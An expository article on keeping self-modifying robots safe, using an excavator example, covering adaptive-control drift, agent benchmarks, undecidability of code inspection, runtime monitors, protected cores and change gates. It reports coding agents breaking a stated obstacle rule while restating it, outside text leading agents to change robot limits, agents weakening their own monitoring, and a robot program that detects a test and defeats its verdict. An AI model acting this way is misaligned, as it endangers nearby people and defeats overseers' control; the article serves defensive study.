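Their product contains the term a · c · sin²(ωt). A sine wave averages zero over time, but its square is never negative and averages one half. After a time t, the gain has therefore moved by about

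−½ · γ · a · c · t

No value of the gain removes the vibration completely, so the gain keeps moving in the same direction.

Every real machine has some fast behaviour that its model leaves out, such as the flexing of a boom or the delay before a valve opens. Engineers call this unmodelled dynamics, and it makes a very large gain dangerous, though such a gain might do no harm on a simple enough machine. At some frequency, the delays add up to half a cycle, so a correction adds to the error it was supposed to cancel. The resulting oscillation dies away if the gain is low, but grows once the gain has drifted high enough.

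Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulation that a small, steady oscillation can make an adaptive controller unstable. They asked the controller to hold a constant output and added the oscillation as a disturbance. The output settled to a ripple, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the system became unstable. With a constant target, the gain drifted at every disturbance frequency they tried. Halving the size of the disturbance slows the drift by a factor of four, which delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

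This kind of failure is hard to catch by testing. A controller could pass an hour-long acceptance test and then become unstable on its third day at work, with little warning in the machine's movement, so engineers would need to record the gains as well as the movement.

In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded more bluntly that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The 1985 version limits that conclusion to the algorithms as they appeared in the literature. By then, researchers were working on remedies, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, divide broadly into two groups.

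One group keeps the rule but varies the commands more, so that the gain's real effect on the machine outweighs the disturbance. An excavator might have to make extra arm movements just so its controller can learn from them. Rohrs and colleagues call this a delicate trade-off, since fast movements can also excite the unmodelled dynamics.

The other group changes the rule. For example, a "dead zone" stops adaptation whenever the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. Another common change is a "leak", which pulls the gain back towards a value k₀ that engineers trust:

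dk/dt = −γ · e · w − σ · (k − k₀)

If a disturbance pushes the gain at a constant rate r, the leak stops the gain r/σ away from k₀. But the leak also pulls the gain away from better values.

Engineers can also set hard bounds on the gain. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that such bounds stop the signals from growing without limit, whatever the command, for a class of simple systems that includes the Rohrs example. The machine may still follow its commands badly, and the proof does not extend to an arm with several joints, but bounds suit level 1 adaptation well.

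In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring whether the signals contain enough information to learn from, and switching adaptation off when they do not. Rohrs and colleagues wanted a stable backup controller. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) still treats robustness as a separate design step. Its ideal case assumes, among other things, that the designer knows the delay between a command and its effect and the direction in which the command moves the machine.

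These remedies are harder to apply at higher levels of adaptation. A neural network that keeps training on site (level 2) also changes its weights to reduce an error, but bounds on single weights help little. Regularisation, machine learning's counterpart to the leak, keeps the weights small, but small weights do not guarantee a stable arm.

At level 4, a coding agent might raise a gain because the arm was slow in the last trial, or write its own adaptation rule. A trial of 1,000 steps, as in Kumar's experiments, could easily be too short to reveal a slow drift. Swapping one stable controller for another can also cause instability, so checking the new code alone is not enough.

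### A stated rule that the agent breaks

A stable controller can still carry out a bad plan. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, measured how often a coding agent kept to an explicit safety rule. A simulated robot arm had to move household objects without touching a particular obstacle, such as putting orange juice in a basket without hitting a wine bottle. The obstacle stood close to the target object in half of the 32 tasks and on the natural path for carrying that object in the other half. Each task had ten random starting conditions, giving 320 episodes per version of the agent. An episode counted as a collision if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre.

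The researchers tested two OpenAI models in three versions of the agent. The first used the model alone, the second added a library of skills from earlier tasks and a frozen policy for grasping, and the third added the safety checks. The table shows the percentage of episodes with each result.

| Model | Version of the agent | Task completed | Obstacle not moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Model alone | 31.3 | 50.0 | 22.2 |
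| GPT-5.5 | With skills | 56.2 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With skills and checks | 78.8 | 86.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Model alone | 34.4 | 62.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | With skills | 50.0 | 34.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | With skills and checks | 81.2 | 91.9 | 78.1 |

Without the checks, the GPT-6 Astra agent with skills completed half of its tasks and hit the obstacle in about two thirds of episodes, even though the prompt forbade touching it and the agent mentioned it in its written reasoning. In the orange juice task, the agent acknowledged the bottle and then planned the shortest line to the juice, which went through the bottle. Xu and colleagues, citing two other benchmarks, report that adding the safety requirement to the prompt does not change this behaviour, and that the agent restates the rule before breaking it.

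Part of the explanation is that the skills came from scenes without obstacles, and when one matched the job, the agent reused it without adapting it to the rule. When the obstacle was close to the target, adding skills reduced the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision from 30.6% to 11.9% with GPT-6 Astra, and from 25.6% to 13.1% with GPT-5.5. A construction robot could have the same problem if it built its skill library on empty test ground and then used it on a crowded site.

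Xu and colleagues also blame the length of the conversation. The rule comes near the start, and tens of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) and many images follow it before the arm approaches the obstacle. Other studies have found that language models follow early instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. The explanation seems plausible, but the experiment did not vary the conversation's length, so it does not show how much length contributed.

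The remedy was to check each route outside the language model. An image model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. Separate software rejects the route if the gripper, or an object it is holding, would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The arm does not move until the agent proposes a route that the software accepts. The software checks each stretch again before the arm moves along it, and if the arm gets stuck, the agent plans a new route from there.

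Grasping and releasing need a separate routine, because the gripper has to reach the target even if the obstacle is right beside it. When the gripper would come within 2 centimetres of the obstacle, the routine chooses the approach that keeps the gripper farthest from the obstacle. If no approach leaves enough room, the routine turns the gripper to fit alongside the obstacle and lowers the object straight down.

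With GPT-6 Astra, the route check alone raised collision avoidance from 34.4% to 80.0%, and the grasping routine alone raised it to 49.4%. Together they raised it to 91.9%, and task success rose to 81.2%. The system blocks bad movements and also makes the agent look for a way around. A command filter from earlier work, which adjusts movements as they happen, avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes on the same benchmark, though with a different policy.

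The team also tested two tasks on a real arm with GPT-5.5, running 20 trials of each. The checks raised average task success from 27.5% to 65.0% and collision avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5%, but the arm still hit something in seven of 40 trials. In simulation, the best version hit something in about 26 of 320 episodes. Neither rate would be acceptable for an excavator working near people on a building site.

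The check also has gaps. It tests only whether the route meets the obstacle's box, whose position is approximate. It covers the gripper and its load but not the rest of the arm. On an excavator, the boom or the back of the turning cab could hit someone while the bucket kept to an approved route. The obstacles in these tests were household objects that stood still unless the robot hit them, whereas people and vehicles on a site move. Most importantly, the instruction named the obstacle the software had to look for. The check also needs to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

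### A hazard that nobody mentions

People often give instructions that are harmless in most places but dangerous where the robot is. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) introduces ArmedAgent, a benchmark that includes such cases. In one, the user asks the robot to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In another, the task is to turn on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. The agent can recognise the danger only by looking at the scene. It should then stop, or explain the risk and wait for confirmation.

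The benchmark has 36 tasks in a simulator with a single robot arm. In some tasks, the user deliberately asks for something harmful. Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models in the coding agent Codex, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave five sets of results. They also found that text from outside sources could lead agents to change a robot's configured limits.

Between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and the effort. No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, so in all the remaining episodes the agent tried to do the task but failed to cause the harm.

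For GPT-6 Astra, the unsafe share rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high. In the tasks where an ordinary request leads to harm, it was 71%, 76% and 94%, respectively. More reasoning evidently helped the agent finish the job without leading it to question whether the job was safe.

The sample is only 36 tasks, and the percentages are consistent with one run of each, so a single task changes the overall result by nearly three points. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 72% figure would be compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 84%. Sun and Zhang also chose every task because it could end badly, so the results do not show how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary work. The complete absence of refusals is harder to attribute to chance.

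Five further runs on a real arm, one per task, all ended in the harmful outcome. When the user asked the robot to wipe a green object, it rubbed a bare computer memory module with a visibly wet tissue, although the wrist camera showed the module clearly. Another run is weaker evidence of a missed hazard because the paper describes the task in two ways. In the main text, the robot carries a cup of water over a memory module, but in the caption, the task is to pour the liquid onto a circuit board. If the caption is right, the user asked for the damage.

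The equivalent on a building site might be an order to dig a trench where warning tape in the soil marks a buried cable. A route check like SafeHarness's would help only if a person or other software had already listed the cable as an obstacle.

### What better models might cure

Failing to notice visible hazards seems the easiest of these problems to fix. The memory module was in plain view, and a current model can explain why water damages electronics. Training could teach an agent to inspect the scene and ask before acting. Sun and Zhang compared models and levels of effort but did not test training or instructions meant to produce this habit, so their results do not rule out that approach. Their results do suggest that general ability alone will not produce the habit. Until an agent has it, greater skill with the arm will make these tests end badly more often.

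The evidence on stated rules is mixed. On its own, GPT-6 Astra completed the task without touching the obstacle in 30.9% of episodes, compared with 22.2% for GPT-5.5. The newer model did worse than the older one with skills added (18.8% compared with 31.3%) but better with the checks (78.1% compared with 73.1%). This is one comparison between two models from the same company, and a later model might learn to revise an old skill when something is in the way. For now, the newer model works better with an outside check than the older one does, but it cannot replace the check.

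A better model will not solve problems that come from missing measurements. It cannot avoid a buried pipe that is on no plan and that no sensor detects, and a route planned around a badly measured box may still hit the real object. A capable coding agent may well know the 1980s remedies for drifting gains and write a bound or a leak into its controller, but to choose the numbers it would still need to know how much this particular boom flexes and how slowly its valves respond. Both can change as the machine wears and the oil warms up.

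## Limiting what a robot may change

An excavator that adapts its digging has to rewrite some of its own software, but it does not need to rewrite the software that stops it when a person comes close. Engineers can therefore put the stop function, and anything else that safety depends on, in a protected core of software and settings that the adapting part of the robot cannot change.

Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that no inspection program can be right about all code. Without such a boundary, the robot could propose any code, and a designer couldn't rely on another program to judge every proposal correctly. The proof also indicates which restrictions would make inspection possible.

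### Why no program can inspect all code

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself finish, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the result was "finishes" and finish at once if the result was "runs forever".

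Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this result to behaviour in general. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is whether the code will ever swing the arm into an area where people are standing. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a file is shorter than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

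Suppose an inspection program could always answer the question about the arm. Take any program A and input I, and write this controller:

1. Keep the arm still and run A on I.
2. If A finishes, swing the arm into the area.

The controller is unsafe if A finishes and safe if A runs forever. By deciding whether the controller is safe, the inspection program would therefore also decide whether A finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve in general. A similar construction works for any other behaviour that the theorem covers.

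A real robot has to issue a command in every control cycle, so it cannot wait for another program to finish. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) therefore gives a separate proof for robots. In the proof, a robot obeys a rule, such as a traffic law, while running 100 steps of an unrelated program in each cycle. If that program ever finishes, the robot starts to break the rule. An observer who could always tell from the code whether a robot will keep to the rule could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

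This proof assumes unlimited memory, because the unrelated program may need more and more of it. With finite memory, an inspector could in principle check every possible state of the computer. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that examining one computer this way takes a much bigger one.

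### A robot that contradicts its inspector

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also give an argument that works with limited memory. Two excavators running the same program can illustrate this. The first can send the second a message either to wait or to swing its arm while a worker stands within reach. An observer has a device that reads both machines' programs and the second machine's situation, and predicts whether the first machine's message will comply with the safety rule.

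The excavators' program can make the device's prediction wrong if it can use the same device. Before sending its message, the first machine uses the device to predict what a robot with the other's program would send in this situation. Since both run the same program, the prediction also applies to the first machine. If the device predicts a permitted message, the machine sends the forbidden one, and if the device predicts a forbidden message, it sends the permitted one.

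The argument applies to any deterministic device that always answers yes or no. It assumes that the robot can consult the device and has enough memory to do so. Hiding the device from the robot would block this construction, but not the one based on the halting problem.

A better defence is to allow the answer "cannot tell". A change gate, the set of checks a proposed change must pass before the robot installs it, can treat that answer as a no. It would then reject the contradictory excavator's program, along with some safe programs it cannot analyse.

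Testing the robot as well as reading its code does not solve the problem. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, consider an inspector who reads the program and chooses the situations the robot faces. If the robot can detect when the test has ended and what the verdict was, it can then behave in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Few engineers would write such a program on purpose, but a gate that must give a correct yes or no for arbitrary code has to handle it.

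### What the proofs leave open

These results all apply to inspectors that must judge every possible program correctly. A designer can allow only some programs, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest.

A designer can also require each program to come with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes this approach, called proof-carrying code. A computer checks the proof before running the program. Whoever wrote the code has to find the proof, which can be very hard, but checking it is comparatively easy. The drawback is that the robot cannot run safe programs for which nobody has found a proof.

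*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion by applying Rice's theorem to self-modification. Even when engineers know the present program is safe, no general method can determine in advance whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting automatic guarantee of safety.

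That conclusion is too broad for robots that can make only limited changes to themselves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes. For example, a robot can keep adjusting its digging depth every day without losing its safety guarantee, as long as it stays within a range that engineers have proved safe.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

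A runtime monitor may be able to stop a program at the moment it goes wrong, even if nobody could have judged the program beforehand. Schneider worked out what such a monitor can achieve if it can inspect each step before the program takes it and halt the program if necessary. The monitor has no information about what the program would do later, so it can catch only violations that are recognisable from the steps up to that point.

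In formal terms, let P be the set of runs that a rule allows. The rule is a "safety property" if every run σ outside P goes wrong beyond repair after some finite number of steps i:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run, and τ is any continuation. "The bucket never enters the exclusion zone" is a safety property, because nothing the excavator does later can undo an entry. "The excavator eventually finishes the trench" is not a safety property, because an excavator that hasn't finished yet might still do so. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, so they can keep a newly written routine from moving the bucket into the zone but cannot make it dig well.

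A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either, because it can block a program's actions but cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In one of its examples, nobody may log in to a computer system for three units of time after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins. In another, the system has to answer each request within three units, which a monitor cannot enforce because it has no action to block when the time runs out.

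A monitor on an excavator can enforce a rule against slewing (turning the cab and arm) for three seconds after a sensor fault. But it cannot guarantee, just by blocking commands, that the arm will be at rest one second after a person enters the zone, because a heavy arm keeps moving after the command ends. Engineers have to restate the second requirement as a limit on something the monitor controls, for example by forbidding any slew speed from which the brakes need more than a second to stop the arm.

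Ending a computer program is usually harmless, but stopping an excavator while it holds a concrete pipe over a trench with workers in it may be more dangerous than letting it carry on. The monitor then needs a safe command to send instead, typically from a simple, already verified fallback controller that takes over. The monitor also has to step in while the fallback controller can still succeed, so it cannot wait until the pipe drops. It has to keep the machine in its safe set, the states from which the machine can still avoid every listed hazard, including a dropped pipe.

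### Numbers within fixed ranges

Monitoring works alongside limits on what the adapting software may write. In level 1 adaptation, the strictest level that still allows changes, the robot may change only certain numbers, each between a minimum and a maximum. The protected core only has to check each new value against its limits. If engineers have shown that the controller is safe for every combination of values in those ranges, later changes within them need no new evidence.

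If a robot may change more than a few numbers, engineers can't test every combination and need a mathematical proof that covers them all. Ten numbers with ten possible settings each give ten billion combinations.

The evidence must also cover changing conditions, such as air density, which made some of the X-15's permitted gains unsafe. On an excavator, the safe maximum might depend on the load in the bucket or the temperature of the oil, and the protected core would have to measure these itself. The core should also limit how fast a setting can change, because switching between settings that are each stable can make a machine unstable.

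A robot restricted in this way can fix only the faults that its designers expressed as numbers, so it could not make a repair like the one to the reversed sign in Kumar's stacking task.

### Recombining verified behaviours

A robot with somewhat more freedom can choose and order behaviours that engineers have already verified. For each behaviour, engineers must prove that if the robot starts in a permitted starting state, it stays in the safe set and ends in a permitted starting state for any behaviour that may follow. Every sequence of behaviours is then safe, however long, because each behaviour begins in a state that its proof covers.

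Melo and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. They argue that a finite set of proven parts and proven ways to combine them is enough to build an unlimited number of systems that keep the guarantee. They also warn that a system can loop forever even if each of its parts always finishes. An excavator, for example, could complete every scoop safely but keep digging at the same rock all night. They propose a counter that ends the loop, much like RoboDuo's limit of three attempts per step.

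Software can sometimes prove that a robot will obey a rule. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question becomes decidable if both the robot and the rule can be described by finite automata, models with a fixed list of states and transitions. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists many projects that used such models. In one, small wheeled robots could switch operating modes while running, and the researchers modelled each mode as an automaton that also keeps track of time.

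These proofs apply only to the model, and soil is hard to model accurately. A scoop that always ends safely in uniform ground may end somewhere unexpected if the bucket catches on a buried slab. The protected core should therefore check the machine's actual state before each new behaviour begins.

A robot that can only recombine existing behaviours cannot produce a new kind of movement. For example, the ETH excavator loses sight of small rocks behind its bucket. It could draw back and look from the side only if engineers had already supplied the behaviours for doing so.

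### A small purpose-built language

An agent can invent new routines but be limited in what they do if it must write them in a small language designed for the job. The language might have instructions to move the bucket to a point, read a pressure or repeat a step up to a stated number of times, but none to open files, use the network or loop without limit. *Code as Policies* scans Python programs for forbidden commands, whereas a small language leaves those commands out. The language can also attach a unit to each number, so that a program that uses an angle as a length is rejected before it runs.

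Without unlimited loops, every control cycle finishes, and engineers can work out how long it may take. But they still can't always work out how the robot will behave over many cycles. The impossibility proof applies even to Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robots, which have this restriction, because the program stores its unrelated calculation in memory and continues it in the next cycle.

The language therefore has to limit memory as well. A program with 16 bits of memory has only 65,536 states, and a computer can check them all if the sensor readings also fall into a small number of categories. The projects that Luckcuck and colleagues list include RAVON, a mobile outdoor robot. Its developers modelled its control network in Quartz, a language whose programs advance in clearly defined steps, and verified it with a model checker, which searches a system's possible states for violations.

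The agent loses access to the code inside any instruction the language treats as finished. If "find the rock" is one such instruction, the agent can call it but cannot repair a mistake inside it.

### Free code behind a fixed command interface

The loosest arrangement lets the agent write any program but gives that program only one way to reach the machine. The program might send five speeds, as the boulder policy does, to the protected core, which passes on, alters or refuses each command. Engineers can then prove some facts without reading the agent's code. For example, if the core never passes on a slew command above a certain speed, no program the agent writes can command the machine to slew faster.

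According to Schneider, a monitor works only if it sees every relevant step and the program it watches cannot write to it. A rule against sending messages, for instance, can be bypassed if it misses any way to send one, and some of those ways may lie deep in the system. On an excavator, the rule would have to cover maintenance connections and any setting that changes what a command does. If the agent can edit the valve calibration, a command for half a metre per second might move the arm at twice that speed and still pass the check.

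Limits on single commands, like the clamps on Kumar's controller, are not enough either, because small movements add up. The core has to track where the arm and the obstacles are, and it cannot protect anything that its sensors do not detect and its records do not include.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate layer of rule checks between an AI agent and a robot, tested in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task and made it unsafe to continue, the system continued in every case without the layer and in 22.2% of cases with it. That is a large improvement, but the layer still fails far too often to be the only protection on a heavy machine.

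This arrangement restricts adaptation the least. The agent could write new vision code, new digging motions or a different kind of controller, as long as the resulting commands stay within the core's limits. But engineers have proof only that the core will enforce certain limits, not that the new code will do its job.

### Keeping the boundary in place

The computer has to block changes to the safety settings, because an instruction not to change them is weak protection. Sun and Zhang found that outside text could lead agents to change configured limits, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring.

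Separate permissions are the cheapest way to limit what a robot may change. The operating system runs the agent's code under an account that can write new digging routines but can only read the safety limits. A technician's account can change those limits, so the agent must not have the technician's password. A flaw in the operating system could still give the agent more access than intended.

**Separate processors** give stronger protection. The agent's code runs on one computer, and the protected core runs on another, which alone controls the valves. If new code crashes or uses up its computer's memory, the core keeps working. The core also needs its own sensor data. If it gets people's locations from vision code that the agent may rewrite, a bad change to that code can disable the exclusion zone even if the core is unchanged.

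**Read-only storage** keeps the core on a chip that the robot's processors can read but cannot write to. Restarting the robot restores the original version. But while the robot is running, part of the core may be in ordinary working memory, which needs separate protection. To fix a mistake in the core, someone has to visit the robot and replace or unlock the chip.

**Signed updates** let the manufacturer change the core remotely. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for the new software, and the robot checks it with a matching public key. Changing even one character of the software makes the signature invalid. A valid signature proves who approved the software, but not that they were right to approve it. The secret key must never be on the robot, or the agent might sign its own changes. The robot should also refuse old versions, since a version with a known fault still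 has a valid signature.

### A permission table for an excavator

Engineers can list in a table what may change, who may change it and what evidence each change requires. The example below is for an imaginary 12-ton excavator, and its limits do not come from any manufacturer or standard.

| Item | Who may change it | Permitted range | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket path | Coding agent | Inside the marked dig area and at least 1 m from any recorded pipe or cable | The core checks the path of the bucket, arm and cab before each movement |
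| Soil estimate (cohesion) | Estimation software, after each scoop | 0 to 105,000 pascals | Earlier tests of the digging controller across the whole range, and agreement with recent pressure readings |
| Slew speed limit, measured at the bucket | Adapting software may lower it; the site supervisor may raise it again | 0 to 3 m/s | To raise it, the supervisor confirms that the reason for lowering it no longer applies |
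| Exclusion zone around the bucket | Adapting software may enlarge it; the supervisor may restore the minimum; only the manufacturer may reduce the minimum | 7 m or more | To reduce the minimum, braking tests with a full bucket and a signed update |
| Emergency stop | Nobody during use; the manufacturer in a workshop | No adjustment | A new inspection and a full set of stopping tests |

The limits for slew speed and the exclusion zone depend on each other. Suppose the bucket moves at speed v, the core takes time t to react, the brakes slow the bucket at a rate a, and a person walks towards it at speed w. To stop before they meet, the machine needs a distance of

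d = v · t + v² / (2a) + w · (t + v/a)

The first two terms are how far the bucket travels before it stops, and the last is how far the person walks in that time. With v = 3 m/s, t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and w = 1.6 m/s, the distance is 6.95 metres, which is why the minimum is 7. A real calculation would add a margin for sensor error. At half the bucket speed, 3.3 metres would be enough. If the manufacturer raised the speed limit without enlarging the zone, each number might look reasonable on its own, but the machine could no longer stop in time. The core should therefore check the speed limit and the zone size together.

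In this table, the adapting software can make the slew limit and the exclusion zone stricter but cannot relax them. This is a sensible default, but stricter settings are not always safer. If the software enlarged the zone to 50 metres, the excavator might stop so often that the crew looked for a way to switch the protection off. An upper limit on the zone would help prevent this. The excavator might also stop with a load in the air, so a fallback controller that lowers the load would help.

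The table lets the software change the soil estimate, which seems the most harmless item, after every scoop. The estimate's permitted range has been tested only for digging. If engineers later used the estimate to judge whether the edge of a trench could bear the excavator's weight, a value within that range could cause the excavator to fall in.

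## Checking a change before it is installed

A change can stay within every limit in an excavator's permission table and still be bad. For example, a coding agent might write the "look-again" routine to help the excavator find a small rock hidden behind its bucket and approach it from the side. The protected core can keep the bucket inside the dig area, but it cannot determine whether the routine will find the rock or whether digging from the side will undermine the trench wall. The change gate has to check both as thoroughly as possible before the routine controls the machine.

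### A loop for adapting software

Many adaptive systems organise their changes in a loop called MAPE-K (Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute, with shared Knowledge), which researchers at IBM introduced in the early 2000s. A separate program, the manager, runs the loop alongside the ordinary controller.

On the excavator, the Monitor step might detect that the bucket came up without the rock in five of the last eight attempts. The Analyse step compares the images and shows that the bucket hid the rock each time. In the Plan step, the coding agent writes the look-again routine, and the Execute step installs it. All four steps use and add to the Knowledge, which might hold soil estimates, images and the results of earlier changes.

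*Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (2026) notes that MAPE-K loops choose among software variants that engineers listed at design time, and that robots in use seldom change more than parameters. A newly written routine would not be on that list, and it would go straight from Plan to Execute.

### RoboSAPIENS

RoboSAPIENS, a three-year EU-funded research project coordinated by Aarhus University in Denmark, adds a step called Legitimate between Plan and Execute, turning MAPE-K into MAPLE-K. This step tests each proposed change against the robot's safety requirements, then either passes it to Execute or sends it back to Plan.

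In *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, Baxter, van Acker and colleagues (2025) keep checking separate from planning because a neural network may be good at interpreting an unusual situation or devising a response, but cannot always guarantee that the response is safe. They therefore rule out using a neural network for the Legitimate step. Another loop may adapt the Plan step, but nothing may adapt the Legitimate step, which is in effect part of the protected core.

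The Legitimate step can test a change on a digital twin, a simulation continually updated to match a particular robot and its surroundings. For the look-again routine, the twin would start from the excavator's current posture, the latest scan of the trench and the current soil estimate, whereas an ordinary simulator would use a typical trench. A twin can also help earlier in the loop by detecting situations unfamiliar to the robot, as *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes.

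The project also puts a trustworthiness checker, a kind of runtime monitor, between the loop and the robot. The Legitimate step has already approved the plan, but that approval depends on assumptions, such as where people are, that may be wrong by the time the robot moves. The loop may also need to move the robot just to collect data. For example, the project's research ship has to sail a zigzag course to measure how it handles, and the checker has to make sure there is enough clear water first.

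rpio's *Trustworthiness Checker*, a tutorial for the checker's software, shows how engineers write the rules. A specification names the incoming streams of data and defines new streams calculated from them. In the simplest example, the output is the sum of two inputs. For an excavator, an engineer could define an output that is true only while the nearest person is farther away than the machine's current stopping distance.

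*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes the four systems on which the project tests its methods. One is a fleet of mobile robots that must avoid moving obstacles. Another is a robot arm that replaces screens and batteries in used laptops, and the third is a factory robot that adjusts its safety measures to the people around it. The fourth is the *Gunnerus*, a Norwegian research vessel that was lengthened by five metres in a 2018 refit, so its software has to relearn how the ship moves. None of the four systems digs, but the ship's problem resembles that of an excavator after its crew has fitted a different arm.

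Any gate checks only for problems somebody has thought of. To address this weakness, researchers in the same study built a tool that uses a language model to help engineers list what could be uncertain about a robot. Sixteen practitioners rated the tool's usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The study measured their opinions, so it does not show whether their lists became more complete.

### What the project has tested so far

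Baxter and colleagues give the clearest account of the whole loop in operation. They used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot, with debris blocking part of its laser scanner's view. The Analyse step estimated from recent scans which directions were blocked. The Plan step found the shortest series of turns that would let the robot see in those directions, and the software used a default safe plan if the Legitimate step rejected that plan. The robot found its way in many heavily obstructed scenarios, though more slowly.

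Trials on the real robot revealed two faults that had not appeared in simulation. Noise in the laser readings looked like brief blockages and made the robot spin needlessly. The scanner's driver also did not follow the usual standard, so it was hard to tell a blocked direction from one with nothing in range. Needless turns are harmless on a small robot, but an excavator that swung its cab in response to a false blockage could hit someone. The robot's plans contained only turning commands, so the experiment did not test how the loop handles new control code.

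Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* reported first findings on the factory robot in January 2026. The robot works fast while the area is empty. When a person approaches, it slows to a speed limit that depends on which part of the person's body it could hit. The institute gave no measurements.

Other results concern the quality of the checks themselves. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) generates routes that should force the ship to adapt, so that engineers can see whether the Plan and Legitimate steps respond correctly. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, measured whether a set of test images would reveal a faulty image-recognition network. They degraded seven networks by switching off random neurons during use, then ran eight sets of tests on them. One of their scores is the share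 of objects found by the original network that the degraded one missed:

score = missed / (missed + matched)

If a site's test photos show only workers in bright vests against a plain background, even a badly degraded network might find them all. The test's own score would then be close to zero, and engineers would know that passing the test meant little.

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an official EU summary, RoboSAPIENS aims for technology readiness level 4 (technology that works in a laboratory). In August 2025, *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* still described the loop as planned for the mobile robot, and the project's work plan schedules laboratory validation on all four machines until the end of 2026. No published result appears to show the complete loop approving new control code on any of them. *Software Engineering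 for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda written partly by project members, still lists verifying adaptive behaviour under uncertainty as an open problem.

### Finding the skill that failed

Wen and colleagues' system, RoboRSI, has put newly written code through an acceptance check many times on a physical robot. Its programs consist of skills that call other skills. Each skill has a postcondition, a test of whether it achieved its purpose, such as whether the object is now in the bin.

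After a failed run, a language model called the Reviewer goes through the skills in the order in which they finished, v₁ to vₘ, and looks for the first whose postcondition was false:

k* = min { k : φₖ(τ) = 0 }

Here τ is the record of the run, and φₖ(τ) is 1 if skill k achieved its purpose and 0 if it did not. A skill finishes before the skill that called it, so this rule leads to where the failure began. If an excavator tips an empty bucket over a truck because the camera lost the rock, the repair belongs in the skill that finds the rock, since more attempts at tipping would not help. The method depends on accurate postconditions. If one is true for a skill that failed, the search skips that skill and selects a later one.

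The Reviewer then writes a patch, Δ, which may change only the failing skill and the skills that belong to it. If the patch has to change how other skills call this one, it must cover those callers too. The next version of the skill library is

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ⊕ V(Δₜ; Hₜ)

The next library is the current library (Gₜ) plus the patch, if the patch passes validation (V). Validation includes a review, software tests and a replay of recent runs (Hₜ). If the patch fails, V returns an empty patch and the library stays the same.

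Confining the patch also limits how much harm it can do. If J is the overall failure rate and p(q) is the share of the robot's work that consists of task q, then

|J(Gₜ₊₁) − J(Gₜ)| ≤ Σ p(q), summed over the tasks that can use the changed skills

A patch to a skill used in 5% of jobs can therefore raise the failure rate by at most five percentage points. For a skill that every job uses, the limit is 100 points, which offers no protection. The formula also assumes that the patch affects other tasks only through the program. This can fail on a building site, where a bad digging skill can leave a hole in the path of the next job.

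Wen and colleagues compared a confined patch with an unconfined one on one failed task in simulation. The confined patch changed 50 lines and succeeded in both trials. The unconfined patch changed 104 lines and succeeded in one of the two, so the gate rejected it.

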